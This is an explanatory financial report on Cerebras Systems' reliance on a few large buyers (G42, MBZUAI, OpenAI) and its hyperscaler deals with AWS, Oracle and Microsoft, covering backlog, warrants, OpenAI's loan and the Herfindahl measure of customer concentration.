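# Cerebras's three hyperscaler customers and its reliance on a few large buyers, to late 2026

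## Cerebras's products and how reliance on a customer is measured

Cerebras Systems is a California company that makes AI chips the size of a dinner plate. By November 2026 it had reached agreements with three hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centers at very large scale and rent computing to others. The three were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Oracle and Microsoft, and none was yet a large source of revenue for Cerebras. The main services that AWS and Oracle planned to sell on its chips were due in 2027, as was the first revenue from Microsoft.

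Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026) dates the launch on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models, to the first quarter of 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) gives only the year for the launch on Oracle's cloud. Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026) reports that Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts that Microsoft revenue should begin to appear in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Microsoft was the last of the three hyperscalers to become a customer, and ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026) gives no terms because Cerebras had disclosed none.

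The hyperscalers matter because Cerebras has long depended on very few buyers. For years most of its revenue came from two Abu Dhabi organizations, the technology group G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now accounts for most of the revenue Cerebras has under contract for future years. Investors use the term customer concentration for the degree to which a company's revenue comes from a few buyers. A well-known new customer reduces this concentration only if it spends enough to lower the largest buyers' share of revenue.

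### The wafer-scale chip

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a processor on a round silicon wafer and then cut them apart. The 12-inch wafer could hold dozens or even hundreds of chips, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter* (2026). Cerebras instead makes a single "wafer-scale" processor from the whole wafer. The current model has an area of 46,225 square millimeters, 4 trillion transistors and 900,000 cores (the small units that do the calculating), according to the prospectus for the company's May 2026 stock market listing (Cerebras, 2026).

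Cerebras compares its chip with Nvidia's B200, a graphics processor (GPU) with 208 billion transistors. Cerebras describes its chip as 58 times the size of the leading GPU, and SiliconANGLE (2026) applied that multiple to the B200. But the prospectus lists the B200's combined silicon at about 1,600 square millimeters, which makes Cerebras's wafer-sized chip roughly 29 times as large. The figure of 58 fits a comparison with only one of the two pieces of silicon in the B200 package.

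The size helps most with inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's stored numbers from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A GPU keeps most of those numbers in separate memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras puts 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer itself, next to the cores. Its founders write in the prospectus that data moves thousands of times faster within a chip than between chips, and they claim that the system runs many workloads at up to 15 times the speed of leading GPU systems.

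A model with 70 billion stored numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. At 44 gigabytes per wafer, it would need four wafers, and a service with many users needs far more. A serious customer therefore tends to place a large order, which is one reason a few customers can make up much of Cerebras's revenue. Converge Digest likewise concluded from the company's listing documents that large installations can concentrate revenue in a few customers and make it arrive unevenly.

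### Ways to buy from Cerebras

A customer that wants full control of its data can buy the machines and run them on its own premises. Cerebras usually counts that revenue when it ships or delivers the hardware, or when the customer accepts it, so one large shipment can raise one quarter's revenue and make the next quarter look weak. The founders call hardware revenue "lumpier". The machines often come with support contracts of one to five years, which bring in steadier revenue.

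The second route is to rent. Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for January to March 2026, describes two main rental models. Under Dedicated Capacity, Cerebras reserves computing for one customer, generally on "take-or-pay" terms, which means the customer pays whether or not it uses the machines. Cerebras records the revenue over the life of the contract. Under On-Demand, customers pay for tokens as they use them or buy a bundle in advance. They can also rent machines for a training run of fixed length. Many customers have started on demand and moved to dedicated capacity as their needs grew, so a small account can become a large commitment.

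Buyers can also reach Cerebras through another company's cloud. The simplest arrangement is a listing on AWS Marketplace or Microsoft Marketplace, which are catalogs where cloud customers find and pay for other companies' services. Cerebras also sells through IBM, Vercel, OpenRouter and Hugging Face. A listing doesn't commit anyone, including the marketplace's operator, to buy anything, so Cerebras earns money from it only when a customer places an order.

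Cerebras was already on both the AWS and Microsoft marketplaces when it filed its first-quarter report, months before it announced an agreement with Microsoft. In that report, it named OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and AWS, but not Microsoft, among the customers it needed to keep.

A hyperscaler can also install Cerebras machines in its own data centers and sell the service under its own brand. AWS agreed to be the first to do so, according to Cerebras's *Prospectus Summary*. The contract determines how much the hyperscaler must buy, and whether it must buy anything beyond a first batch.

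Reselling also makes the word "customer" ambiguous. In most of the prospectus it means the end customer, the organization that uses the computing, but in the financial statements it means the party that Cerebras invoices. If a thousand companies used Cerebras chips through AWS and AWS paid the bill, the accounts would show one customer, even though no single user mattered much. Having many users would spread the risk that demand dries up, but Cerebras would still be exposed to the risk that AWS stops offering the service. The percentages in the accounts reflect only the second risk.

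### What the accounts disclose

In each quarterly report, Cerebras lists every customer that accounted for 10% or more of its revenue, using labels such as "Customer A" instead of names. It gives a separate list for accounts receivable, the bills customers have not yet paid. The two lists can differ because a customer can owe a lot at the end of a quarter in which it provided little revenue.

The 10% threshold leaves some important buyers out of the revenue list. OpenAI brought in $16.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, just under 9% of total revenue, so it was not listed separately, even though its contract already made up much of Cerebras's future business.

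Two customers on the list may also be related. Accountants treat parties as related when one controls or can strongly influence the other, or when the same owner controls both. A footnote in the first-quarter report marks Customer A and Customer B as related parties "with respect to each other". Cerebras still reports a separate percentage for each, so a reader who looks only at the larger one will understate the dependence. For G42 and MBZUAI, which are related in this sense, it makes sense to consider both the separate shares and their sum, because the two may have separate budgets and needs but the same event can affect both.

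The closest measure of future revenue is backlog, which is contracted revenue that Cerebras has not yet earned and reports as "remaining performance obligations". Backlog was $25.0 billion at the end of March 2026. Cerebras (2026), the company's release of second-quarter results, gave $25.4 billion for June, and 24/7 Wall St reported $26.1 billion for the end of September. Cerebras expected core revenue, an adjusted measure, of $940 million to $960 million for the whole of 2026, so the September backlog was more than 27 times the core revenue expected for the year.

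The backlog figure is of limited use to investors, partly because most of the revenue is years away. In March, Cerebras expected to earn 16% of the backlog, or about $4 billion, within 24 months and another 45% in the two years after that. Deliveries can also be late, at the customer's request or for other reasons. Backlog excludes pay-as-you-go use, which may continue for years, until a customer commits or pays in advance.

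Wheatley thought the small rise in backlog during the third quarter did little to settle concerns that the hyperscaler deals were fairly small. But Feldman said Cerebras had signed the Microsoft agreement only about a month before the November results, after the quarter closed, so the September backlog could not have included it.

### GAAP revenue and core revenue

Cerebras publishes two revenue figures. GAAP revenue follows generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US accounting rules. Core revenue is the company's own figure, which adjusts GAAP revenue in two steps.

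The first step is to remove costs that Cerebras passes on to customers. Under some contracts, Cerebras pays for data center rent, power and fitting-out, then bills the customer for them. GAAP revenue includes these reimbursements, and the matching expense appears in costs. Cerebras does not consider them part of its core business and excludes them from core revenue.

The second step adds back the deduction for customer warrants. A customer warrant gives a customer the right to buy Cerebras shares at a fixed price. In April 2026 Cerebras gave G42 a warrant for 1,655,975 shares at one cent each. It valued the warrant at $90.23 a share, or $149.4 million in total. Accountants treat this much like a discount. Cerebras records the $149.4 million as an asset and gradually subtracts it from revenue, in proportion to the related sales, possibly until October 2031. OpenAI's warrants cover up to 33.4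 million shares, by SiliconANGLE's count, about twenty times as many as G42's. The argument for adding back the deduction is that it involves no cash payment. Other shareholders still bear a cost, because they own a smaller part of the company once the customer takes its shares.

For the third quarter of 2026 the sum runs as follows:

$210.8 million (GAAP revenue) − $16.4 million (passed-through costs) + $36.4 million (warrant deduction) = $230.8 million

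Cerebras reported core revenue of $230.9 million, and rounding accounts for the difference. Analysts had forecast revenue of about $214.7 million. 24/7 Wall St. compared that forecast with GAAP revenue and reported a narrow miss, while Wheatley compared it with core revenue and reported that Cerebras had comfortably beaten expectations. Over the year, GAAP revenue grew 55% and core revenue grew 70%.

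Cerebras calculates its customer percentages from total GAAP revenue, so a buyer's share can change even if the computing it uses doesn't. The share rises when Cerebras passes more rent through to the buyer and falls when the warrant deduction grows. That deduction grew from $2.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $36.4 million in the third, enough to distort a comparison between the two quarters.

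### The Herfindahl index

The Herfindahl index combines customers' shares of revenue into a single number, which is easier to compare from year to year than a list of percentages. It is calculated by squaring each customer's percentage share and adding the results. A company with one customer scores 10,000 (100 squared), while a company with ten equal customers scores 1,000. Squaring gives the most weight to the largest customers, whose departure could do the most damage.

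Take an invented company with five customers:

| Customer | Share of revenue | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 3,600 |
| Q | 20% | 400 |
| R | 8% | 64 |
| S | 7% | 49 |
| T | 5% | 25 |
| Total | 100% | 4,138 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized customers that would produce the same score, here about 2.4. If P and Q are related and an analyst counts them as one buyer with 80%, the index rises to 6,538, equivalent to about 1.5 customers, even though the business itself has not changed.

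An outsider would see only P and Q in this company's accounts, because each of the others accounts for less than 10% of revenue. This matters little, because P and Q alone contribute 4,000. If no hidden customer reaches 10%, the remaining 20% of revenue can add less than 200, however it is divided.

A new customer lowers the index much only if it accounts for a sizable share of revenue. If a sixth buyer took 1% of revenue and the other buyers' shares shrank in proportion, Cerebras's score would fall from 4,138 to about 4,057. At 10%, it would fall to about 3,452. A hyperscaler that signs a contract but buys little would therefore barely change the score.

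### Why concentration matters

The most obvious risk of relying on a large customer is that it will order less. If P in the example cuts its spending by half, the company loses 30% of its revenue, compared with 2.5% if T does the same. Take-or-pay terms reduce the loss, but only until the contract ends and only if the buyer can pay, so a supplier with one dominant customer is also exposed to that customer's financial troubles. A large customer can also help finance its supplier. OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1.0 billion in January 2026 to help build the capacity OpenAI had ordered, which a group of small customers would probably not have done.

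A dominant buyer can also bargain harder. Volume discounts to G42 reduced Cerebras's profit margins in early 2024, according to *Cerebras Systems*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. When the large orders are for hardware, revenue also rises and falls with the delivery schedule of one or two buyers, which makes it hard to tell a slow quarter from a lasting decline.

Finally, a large foreign buyer can draw government attention. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* (2026) recounts that Cerebras withdrew its first filing for a stock market listing in October 2025, amid regulatory scrutiny and concern about how much of its revenue came from G42. It did not file again until April 2026.

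## 2023 to 2025: two related Abu Dhabi buyers supply most of the revenue

Cerebras's revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510.0 million in 2025, and most of the increase came from Abu Dhabi. G42 was the largest customer in 2023 and 2024. Its share of revenue fell sharply in 2025, when MBZUAI, a related buyer, replaced it as the largest customer.

### How G42 became the main customer

G42 sells AI and cloud computing to governments and large companies. In mid-2024 its owners included Microsoft and Mubadala, an investment company that belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. Microsoft became a Cerebras customer more than two years later.

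Cerebras and G42 first agreed to work together in November 2021, when Cerebras announced that G42 would install its CS-2 computers and use them to offer AI computing in the Middle East. That month, a G42 affiliate paid about $40 million for roughly 1% of Cerebras.

Cerebras did not receive large orders until 2023. In a draft prospectus from August 2024, Cerebras (2024) reported that G42 bought cloud services in the second quarter of 2023 and placed its first hardware order in the third. That order was for a cluster of 64 Cerebras computers, each with one wafer-scale chip, and came with a multi-year contract for data center space and operating services. G42 ordered two more clusters later that year. G42 accounted for $65.1 million, or 83%, of Cerebras's 2023 revenue.

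The clusters are part of Condor Galaxy, a group of AI supercomputers that G42 planned to roll out in four phases. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* puts 576 chips in the first machine, Condor Galaxy 1, at a list price of about $900 million. Neither figure fits the draft prospectus. The chips would fill nine clusters of the size G42 first ordered, and the price is almost 14 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue from G42. The figures may be for the whole planned network rather than one machine.

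Cerebras's revenue reached $136.4 million in the first half of 2024, up from $8.7 million a year earlier, and G42 supplied 87% of it. Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42* puts G42's spending at $119.1 million and its share of hardware revenue at 97%. G42's share of total revenue was more than three times the 26% that C3, an AI software company, got from its two largest customers, a concentration Turck had earlier remarked on in *Quick S-1 Teardown*.

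### Prepayments and the $1.43 billion commitment

In April 2024 G42 agreed to order at least $300 million of computing products and services, and in May it paid the $300 million in advance. Cerebras was to use the money to pay the suppliers who would make the machines. If G42 placed no orders, it could demand the unspent part back and take over the rights to any inventory Cerebras had bought with the rest. According to The Next Platform, Cerebras had drawn only $37 million when it filed its prospectus publicly, and held the other $263 million as restricted cash.

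G42 made the larger commitment in May 2024, when it agreed to buy about $1.43 billion of systems, installation and support, or to have a third party buy them. Binding orders and full prepayment were due by February 28, 2025. Cerebras in turn made pricing commitments to G42 through the end of 2025.

The two commitments seem to overlap, so simply adding the sums would be a mistake. In July 2024 G42 ordered $178.7 million of systems and services. Cerebras counted the order toward both the purchases and the prepayment due under the May agreement, although G42 had already paid $300 million under the April agreement.

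After the July order, about $1.25 billion of the commitment remained, and Cerebras's later accounts suggest that G42 did not pay it all on time. Cerebras's cash, including restricted cash, fell from $582.0 million at the start of 2025 to $472.0 million at the end of March, a month after the deadline. Customer deposits fell by $159.6 million over the same period. A prepayment of more than $1 billion would have raised both sharply. G42 may have negotiated a later date or a smaller amount.

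From July 2024 to December 2025, Cerebras earned roughly $566 million from G42 and MBZUAI together, about 40% of the headline figure of $1.43 billion, and some of that revenue probably came from older orders.

### The share purchase that G42 never completed

G42 also planned to become a much larger shareholder. In May 2024 it agreed to buy 22,851,296 preferred shares at $14.66 each, or $335 million in total, subject to regulatory approval. The price was little more than half the $27.74 a share it had paid in 2021.

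Under the agreement, G42 would also gain an option to buy more shares at 17.5% below their market value if it placed a single order of $500 million or its purchases totaled $5 billion.

The 2026 prospectus indicates that the $335 million purchase never took place. In the 2024 draft, Cerebras planned to sell up to 28,649,385 shares of this series to all investors. By the time of the listing, it reported a total of 5,798,089, under an agreement amended in August 2025. The difference is exactly the 22,851,296 shares that G42 was to buy. G42 was also not among the holders of more than 5% of the company in March 2026.

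The abandoned purchase probably distorted Cerebras's reported profits too. A promise to sell shares later at a fixed price, called a forward contract, becomes a liability when the shares rise in value, because the company must sell them for less than they are worth. In its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras (2026) reported a loss of $401.3 million on such a contract in 2024 and a gain of $363.3 million in 2025. Most of both amounts probably relates to G42, because G42 was to buy about 80% of the shares and the contract first affected the accounts in the half-year when Cerebras signed the share agreement. Cerebras reported net income of $237.8 million for 2025. Without the gain and the cost of paying staff in shares, it lost $75.7 million.

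### MBZUAI takes G42's place

Two related buyers, G42 and MBZUAI, still supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. G42's share fell from 85% to 24%, and its spending roughly halved, but MBZUAI supplied 62%, according to Cerebras.

The dollar amounts below come from multiplying each share by total revenue, except for G42's 2023 figure, which Cerebras reported directly.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
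| Total revenue | $78.7 million | $290.3 million | $510.0 million |
| G42 | 83% ($65.1 million) | 85% ($247 million) | 24% ($122 million) |
| MBZUAI | no share given | no share given | 62% ($316 million) |
| Both | at least 83% | at least 85% | 86% ($439 million) |
| Everyone else | up to $13.6 million | up to $44 million | $71 million |

Sales to other customers grew by at least 60% in 2025, but their share of revenue hardly changed because the much larger sales to the two Abu Dhabi buyers grew at a similar pace.

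Customer concentration, measured by the Herfindahl index, was about as high in 2025 as in 2024 if the related buyers G42 and MBZUAI are counted as one. G42 alone contributed 7,225 points in 2024. In 2025, the two contributed 7,396 points as a single buyer with 86% of revenue, compared with 4,420 as separate customers. The remaining customers could add at most about 200 points in either year. A change in US policy toward the Emirates, or in Abu Dhabi's own spending on AI, could affect both buyers.

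G42 could also meet its 2024 commitment through a third party, affiliated or not, such as MBZUAI. G42 told Cerebras that any such buyer would pay G42 or one of its affiliates to run the machines, in facilities that G42 or an affiliate leased. Cerebras would then bill a different customer, while G42 or an affiliate still operated the computers. MBZUAI's orders may have been part of this commitment, but Cerebras did not link the two when it described its customer risks in 2026.

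Sacra nevertheless describes the MBZUAI deal as one of those that offset Cerebras's reliance on G42, and says the university accounted for 78% of 2025 revenue. The prospectus figure is 62%. Sacra's number is probably MBZUAI's share of accounts receivable, which was 77.9% at the end of 2025.

G42 owed 91.0% of Cerebras's receivables at the end of 2024. At the end of 2025, receivables totaled $50.4 million, of which MBZUAI owed about $39 million, or roughly six weeks of its purchases that year. Cerebras had $701.7 million in cash and could have survived a default on that debt, but losing the university's future orders would have hurt it far more.

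### Export licenses

Selling to Emirati buyers exposed Cerebras to US export controls. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced rules that require a license to export certain advanced chips to a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates. Cerebras warned in the risk factors section of its September 2024 public filing that the bureau might take a long time to decide on a license application, refuse it, or attach conditions that the buyer couldn't accept.

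Cerebras had a license to export its CS-2 computers to G42 in the Emirates. It had not needed the license for G42's orders, because every system G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or due to be installed there, which requires no export license. The 2021 plan had been to bring the machines to the Middle East, but in practice G42 was paying for computers in the United States. The license Cerebras described was for the CS-2, and by then the company had introduced a successor, the CS-3.

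Cerebras still faced regulatory risk when the machines stayed in the United States. In January 2024 the bureau proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some customers who trained large AI models. Cerebras warned that such rules could restrict which customers it served, but said export rules had not yet hurt its business in the Emirates.

### The first attempt to list

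The obstacle to Cerebras's stock market listing was whether G42 should own part of the company. This question was separate from export rules, which concern where the machines go.

Cerebras began the process of going public on June 17, 2024, when it confidentially submitted a first draft of its *Form S-1* (Cerebras, 2024). It announced its public filing on September 30 (Cerebras, 2024). The company planned to list in mid-October, according to *Report Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public* (Edwards, 2024), but by October 8 Reuters was reporting a likely delay.

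The cause was a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led body that examines foreign investments for national security risks. Cerebras and G42 had voluntarily notified the committee of the $335 million share sale. They later changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and withdrew the notice on the grounds that such a purchase needed no review.

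The change did not settle the matter. On March 25, 2025, Reuters' *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* cited five sources who said the review was still holding up the listing. US officials worried that G42 could help advanced American technology reach China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras may postpone IPO as US government investigates potential AI tech transfer*. Members of Congress had raised G42's Chinese connections before. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, said in 2024 that he was glad to see the group reduce its investments in Chinese companies, according to NBC Miami.

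Six days later, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee (Bloomberg Law, *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO*, 2025). EnterpriseAM concluded that G42's investment was "finally going through". But in August, Cerebras removed G42's shares from the agreement.

Cerebras raised $1.1 billion from private investors at a valuation of $8.1 billion, and Feldman said the money would not affect its plans to go public. Within days, on October 3, 2025, Cerebras withdrew its IPO filing. It gave no reason beyond its decision not to proceed with that offering, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025).

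SiliconANGLE (2025) linked the delay and the withdrawal to reports of the G42 review. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) also placed the withdrawal amid scrutiny from US regulators. The review explains the missed date in 2024 well, but it explains the withdrawal less well, because Cerebras had announced its clearance six months earlier.

The private round is a simpler explanation for the withdrawal. Renaissance Capital estimated in *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025) that the listing would have raised $800 million, less than Cerebras had just received from private investors. The prospectus, last updated in September 2024, also left out more than a year of growth. Unease about Cerebras's reliance on G42 may still have played a part, because the security clearance did not bring in other customers.

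### Whether the anchor buyer was worth it

Cerebras needed an anchor buyer, a large early customer whose orders would let it build up production. Its founders admit in the 2026 prospectus that the early machines "struggled to find a home", and its 2022 revenue was too small to support a company that lost $177.7 million that year. G42 paid in advance, which Cerebras said reduced the cash it needed to fund production. In return, G42 received a large part of the first machines Cerebras made.

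Cerebras's operating loss, excluding share-based pay, shrank from $71.8 million in the first half of 2023 to $9.5 million in the first half of 2024. Sacra argues that G42 was in effect underwriting the rollout of Condor Galaxy, which gave Cerebras a long-term project instead of a series of difficult individual sales.

The orders also gave Cerebras experience building and running large clusters. They were weaker evidence of broad demand for fast inference, the service on which it later based its growth. Cerebras introduced its inference cloud only in August 2024, after G42 had become its main customer.

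Cerebras's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, rose from 12% in 2022 to 33% in 2023 and 42% in 2024, even though it sold to G42 at a volume discount. According to Sacra's *Cerebras Margins Compressed by G42 Discount*, the margin fell from 50.5% in the first half of 2023 to 41.1% a year later. That comparison overstates the discount's effect, because revenue in early 2023 was tiny and more of it came from services.

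One of Argaam's two arguments against the arrangement is that G42 had conflicting interests, because as a shareholder it wanted Cerebras to be valuable but as a customer it wanted to pay as little as possible. With a stake of about 1%, though, G42 had far more to gain from low prices, since each dollar off its bill cost it only about a cent as an owner. The conflict would have mattered more if the $335 million purchase had gone through.

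Argaam also warns that Cerebras's revenue would collapse if G42 cut its orders. G42's spending fell by about half in 2025, but total revenue rose 76% because MBZUAI, a related buyer, more than made up the difference. Without MBZUAI, revenue would have been about $194 million, a third less than in 2024, because Cerebras's other customers still spent far too little to offset G42's cuts.

### The warrants

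Reuters reported in December 2025 that Cerebras no longer listed G42 among its investors in its new filing, and could not find out why. But that same month Cerebras gave G42 a warrant to buy 1,857,516 shares at $0.01 each, and in April 2026 it added the warrant for 1,655,975 shares at the same price.

G42's December warrant appears to have been worth $152.4 million, the value of the customer warrants Cerebras carried as an asset at the end of 2025. That works out to $82.02 for each of G42's shares, the same value per share as the first part of OpenAI's warrant, which vested in January 2026. Adding the $149.4 million April warrant would bring the value of the rights G42 received to about $302 million, almost two and a half times what it spent with Cerebras in 2025.

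G42 also appears to have used both warrants quickly. The number of non-voting Class N shares outstanding rose from zero at the end of 2025 to 2,026,025 at the end of March 2026. Cerebras received $15.0 million for them, which matches the sale of 168,509 shares at the $89.02 that private investors were then paying, plus 1,857,516 shares at a cent each. By mid-May the total had risen by another 1,655,975, the number of shares in the April warrant. At the May 2026 listing price of $185, the shares from the two warrants were worth about $650 million, and exercising both cost about $35,000.

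## December 2025 to May 2026: the OpenAI contract and the stock market listing

In December 2025 Cerebras signed a contract with OpenAI. Cerebras announced the deal in January 2026 and valued it at more than $20 billion, about 22 times its total revenue from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI became its first very large customer outside Abu Dhabi, and Cerebras featured the contract prominently when it listed on the stock market in May.

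OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1.0 billion and received the right to buy a large block of Cerebras shares for almost nothing. The loan and the shares change what OpenAI effectively pays for computing.

### What OpenAI agreed to buy

The contract, formally a Master Relationship Agreement, requires OpenAI to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity. Data center operators commonly use megawatts, a unit of electrical power, to measure how much computing a site can run. Cerebras expected to deliver the capacity in batches from 2026 through 2028.

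Each tranche has its own service term of three or four years, which OpenAI can extend to a total of five. A tranche that starts in mid-2026 on a three-year term would end in mid-2029, so OpenAI's commitment could start to shrink that year unless the company extends the early tranches. A tranche that starts at the end of 2028 could run until the end of 2033.

At $20 billion for 750 megawatts, each megawatt costs about $26.7 million over the full term, or $6.7 million to $8.9 million a year. With all the capacity running, OpenAI would pay between $5.0 billion and $6.7 billion a year, roughly 10 to 13 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. The company's timetable for its backlog implies a similar amount, about $5.6 billion a year from all customers between April 2028 and March 2030. These figures are rough because the $20 billion is a minimum and may include data center costs that OpenAI reimburses.

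OpenAI also has an option on a further 1.25 gigawatts, which Cerebras would deliver by the end of 2030, bringing the total to 2 gigawatts. At the same price per megawatt, the option would add about $33 billion, but OpenAI does not have to exercise it.

OpenAI can choose how it receives the capacity, which can affect when Cerebras earns the revenue. Cerebras planned to run the first tranches in its own cloud. If OpenAI took later tranches as hardware, Cerebras's revenue would probably vary more from quarter to quarter.

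The two companies also agreed to design future OpenAI models and Cerebras hardware together. By June they had launched Codex-Spark, a coding model that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to Cerebras's first-quarter results release (2026). Joint design could make it harder for OpenAI to switch suppliers, and could lead Cerebras to shape its chips around one customer's needs.

### Who pays for the data centers

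OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for data center costs in addition to paying for computing. In the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras recorded $4.11 million of this pass-through revenue against $3.99 million of costs, a margin of about 3%. The reimbursement protects Cerebras if electricity becomes more expensive.

Cerebras's backlog includes the reimbursements for only the first 250 megawatts. The company leaves out those for the other 500 because the amounts depend on factors it doesn't control. If Cerebras delivers all 750 megawatts, OpenAI should therefore pay more than its share of the backlog.

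Cerebras still carries much of the risk of the leases, because it signs them itself. In the first half of 2026 it signed data center leases that commit it to about $3.9 billion in future payments, though some of that space may be for customers other than OpenAI. It warned that its leases generally last longer than its inference contracts and are hard to end early. If OpenAI left, Cerebras would have to find other customers for the space or keep paying for it while it sat empty. In April 2026 it arranged a $250 million credit line that it could initially use only for guarantees to data center landlords and developers.

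Starting up new sites also reduces profit before they bring in revenue. In June Cerebras forecast that its core gross margin would fall from 47% in the first quarter to between 36% and 38% in the second. The most likely cause is the expense of bringing cloud capacity into service quickly, which Cerebras had warned about in its prospectus. Reimbursed costs and the warrant deduction can't explain the fall, because core gross margin excludes both.

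### The $1.0 billion loan

OpenAI lent Cerebras $1,004.6 million in January 2026, at 6% annual interest. The money went into a restricted bank account, and Cerebras could spend it only on the infrastructure and related work it needed to serve OpenAI. The account also secures the loan. If Cerebras defaults, OpenAI has first claim on whatever remains in the account, so OpenAI's protection shrinks as Cerebras spends the money.

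Cerebras can repay the debt in cash or by supplying OpenAI with computing, hardware or other services. OpenAI waives the interest on any part that Cerebras repays in services. Interest on the full amount, at 6%, would be about $60 million a year.

By the end of March, Cerebras had repaid $21.6 million through services and nothing in cash. Its revenue from OpenAI in the quarter was about $17.7 million before the warrant deduction. OpenAI's first bills therefore probably brought Cerebras little or no new cash, because OpenAI had in effect paid them in advance.

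Under the formal schedule, Cerebras repays the debt in equal installments over three years, starting after it delivers the last of the first 250 megawatts. The final deadline is December 31, 2032. Cerebras seems to have expected to finish much sooner, since it classified $621.3 million of the remaining $982.9 million as due within a year. While it works off the debt, it can report rising revenue from OpenAI without a matching rise in cash.

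Cerebras records interest on OpenAI's early payment even if OpenAI never collects any, because accountants treat an early payment of this size as partly financing. In the first quarter, Cerebras recorded $18.9 million of non-cash interest expense and added the same amount to deferred revenue, which it will count as revenue once it has delivered the service. Some of its future revenue from OpenAI will therefore come from this accounting entry and not from a bill to OpenAI.

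If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach that OpenAI fails to correct, OpenAI can take control of the account, and Cerebras may have to repay the balance and accrued interest immediately. Certain other events, which Cerebras calls "trigger events", have the same effect. Cerebras could then lose its largest source of future revenue and have to repay nearly $1 billion at the same time.

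That risk was more serious in January than after the listing. Cerebras began the year with $701.7 million in unrestricted cash, less than the loan. The May share sale raised about $6.2 billion after costs, enough to repay the original loan amount six times over. But Cerebras would still have had long leases and much less revenue to pay for them.

OpenAI's loan puts Cerebras at more risk than G42's $300 million prepayment did in 2024. G42 could only reclaim the unspent cash and take over inventory, while OpenAI can demand the whole outstanding balance, including money Cerebras has already spent.

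### The warrant and its value

Cerebras issued OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 for all of them. The shares are Class N stock, which has no voting rights but generally converts into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells it.

OpenAI can buy each batch of shares only after meeting the conditions for it to vest. Cerebras sets out three kinds of condition. The table shows each batch's value at $82.02 a share, the figure Cerebras used when it granted the warrant, and at $185, the May listing price.

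| Condition | Shares | Value at $82.02 | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan | 4,459,337 | $366 million | $825 million |
| Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI pays it certain fees | 5,574,171 | $457 million | $1,031 million |
| Capacity delivery milestones, including the optional 1.25 gigawatts | 23,411,518 | $1,920 million | $4,331 million |
| Total | 33,445,026 | $2,743 million | $6,187 million |

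The total is about $2.7 billion only if every batch of shares vests, which requires OpenAI to buy the full 2 gigawatts. At the end of 2025, Cerebras considered it probable that the shares tied to the loan, the committed 750 megawatts and the market value or payment condition would vest, but did not consider this probable for the shares tied to the optional capacity.

Suppose the delivery shares vest in proportion to megawatts. About 8.8 million would then be tied to the committed capacity and 14.6 million to the option. If OpenAI never used the option, it would receive about 18.8 million shares in all, worth $1.5 billion at the grant-date value. That would equal a discount of nearly 8% on a $20 billion contract.

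At the listing price, the same shares would be worth $3.5 billion, or about 17% of the contract. Cerebras's revenue won't reflect that increase, because the deduction from revenue uses the grant-date value. The grant-date value is a fair measure of what Cerebras thought it was giving up when it signed, but the value at the listing price is closer to what other shareholders give up if the share price holds.

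The first batch vested in January, as soon as Cerebras received OpenAI's loan. Its grant-date value was more than a third of the loan, and at the listing price it was worth about four-fifths. Also in January, private investors bought 11.4 million preferred shares at $89.02 each, for about $1.0 billion. OpenAI lent a similar sum and received fewer than half as many shares, but it was also entitled to repayment in cash or computing.

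OpenAI could earn the second batch if Cerebras's market value reached $40 billion or if OpenAI paid enough in fees, so a weak share price might only delay it. Cerebras calculates the market value by multiplying its number of shares by their average closing price over 30 days, weighted by trading volume. With the 226.5 million shares outstanding in mid-June, the threshold was about $177 a share, slightly below the listing price.

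The delivery shares give OpenAI a reason to use its option. At $185 a share, the 14.6 million shares in the illustration would be worth about $2.7 billion, or roughly 8% of the option's estimated $33 billion cost. The incentive rises and falls with Cerebras's share price.

The vesting terms leave some doubt about what happens if Cerebras delivers late. Cerebras linked these shares to "committed delivery dates" in its prospectus, but to delivery itself in its first-quarter report. If reaching the date is enough for shares to vest, OpenAI could receive some before it gets the computing they relate to.

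OpenAI's warrant expires on December 24, 2035, or sooner if the business relationship ends. In that case, OpenAI has five business days after the last purchase commitment and payment obligation end to exercise its vested rights. It had not exercised any by the end of March 2026.

### Customer, lender and prospective shareholder

OpenAI became a customer, lender and prospective shareholder of Cerebras within about a month. It committed to buy in December 2025, received the warrant at the same time and made the loan in January. It had not yet exchanged the warrant for shares. If it takes all the shares and Cerebras issues no others, it will own about 13% of the company, based on the number outstanding in mid-June.

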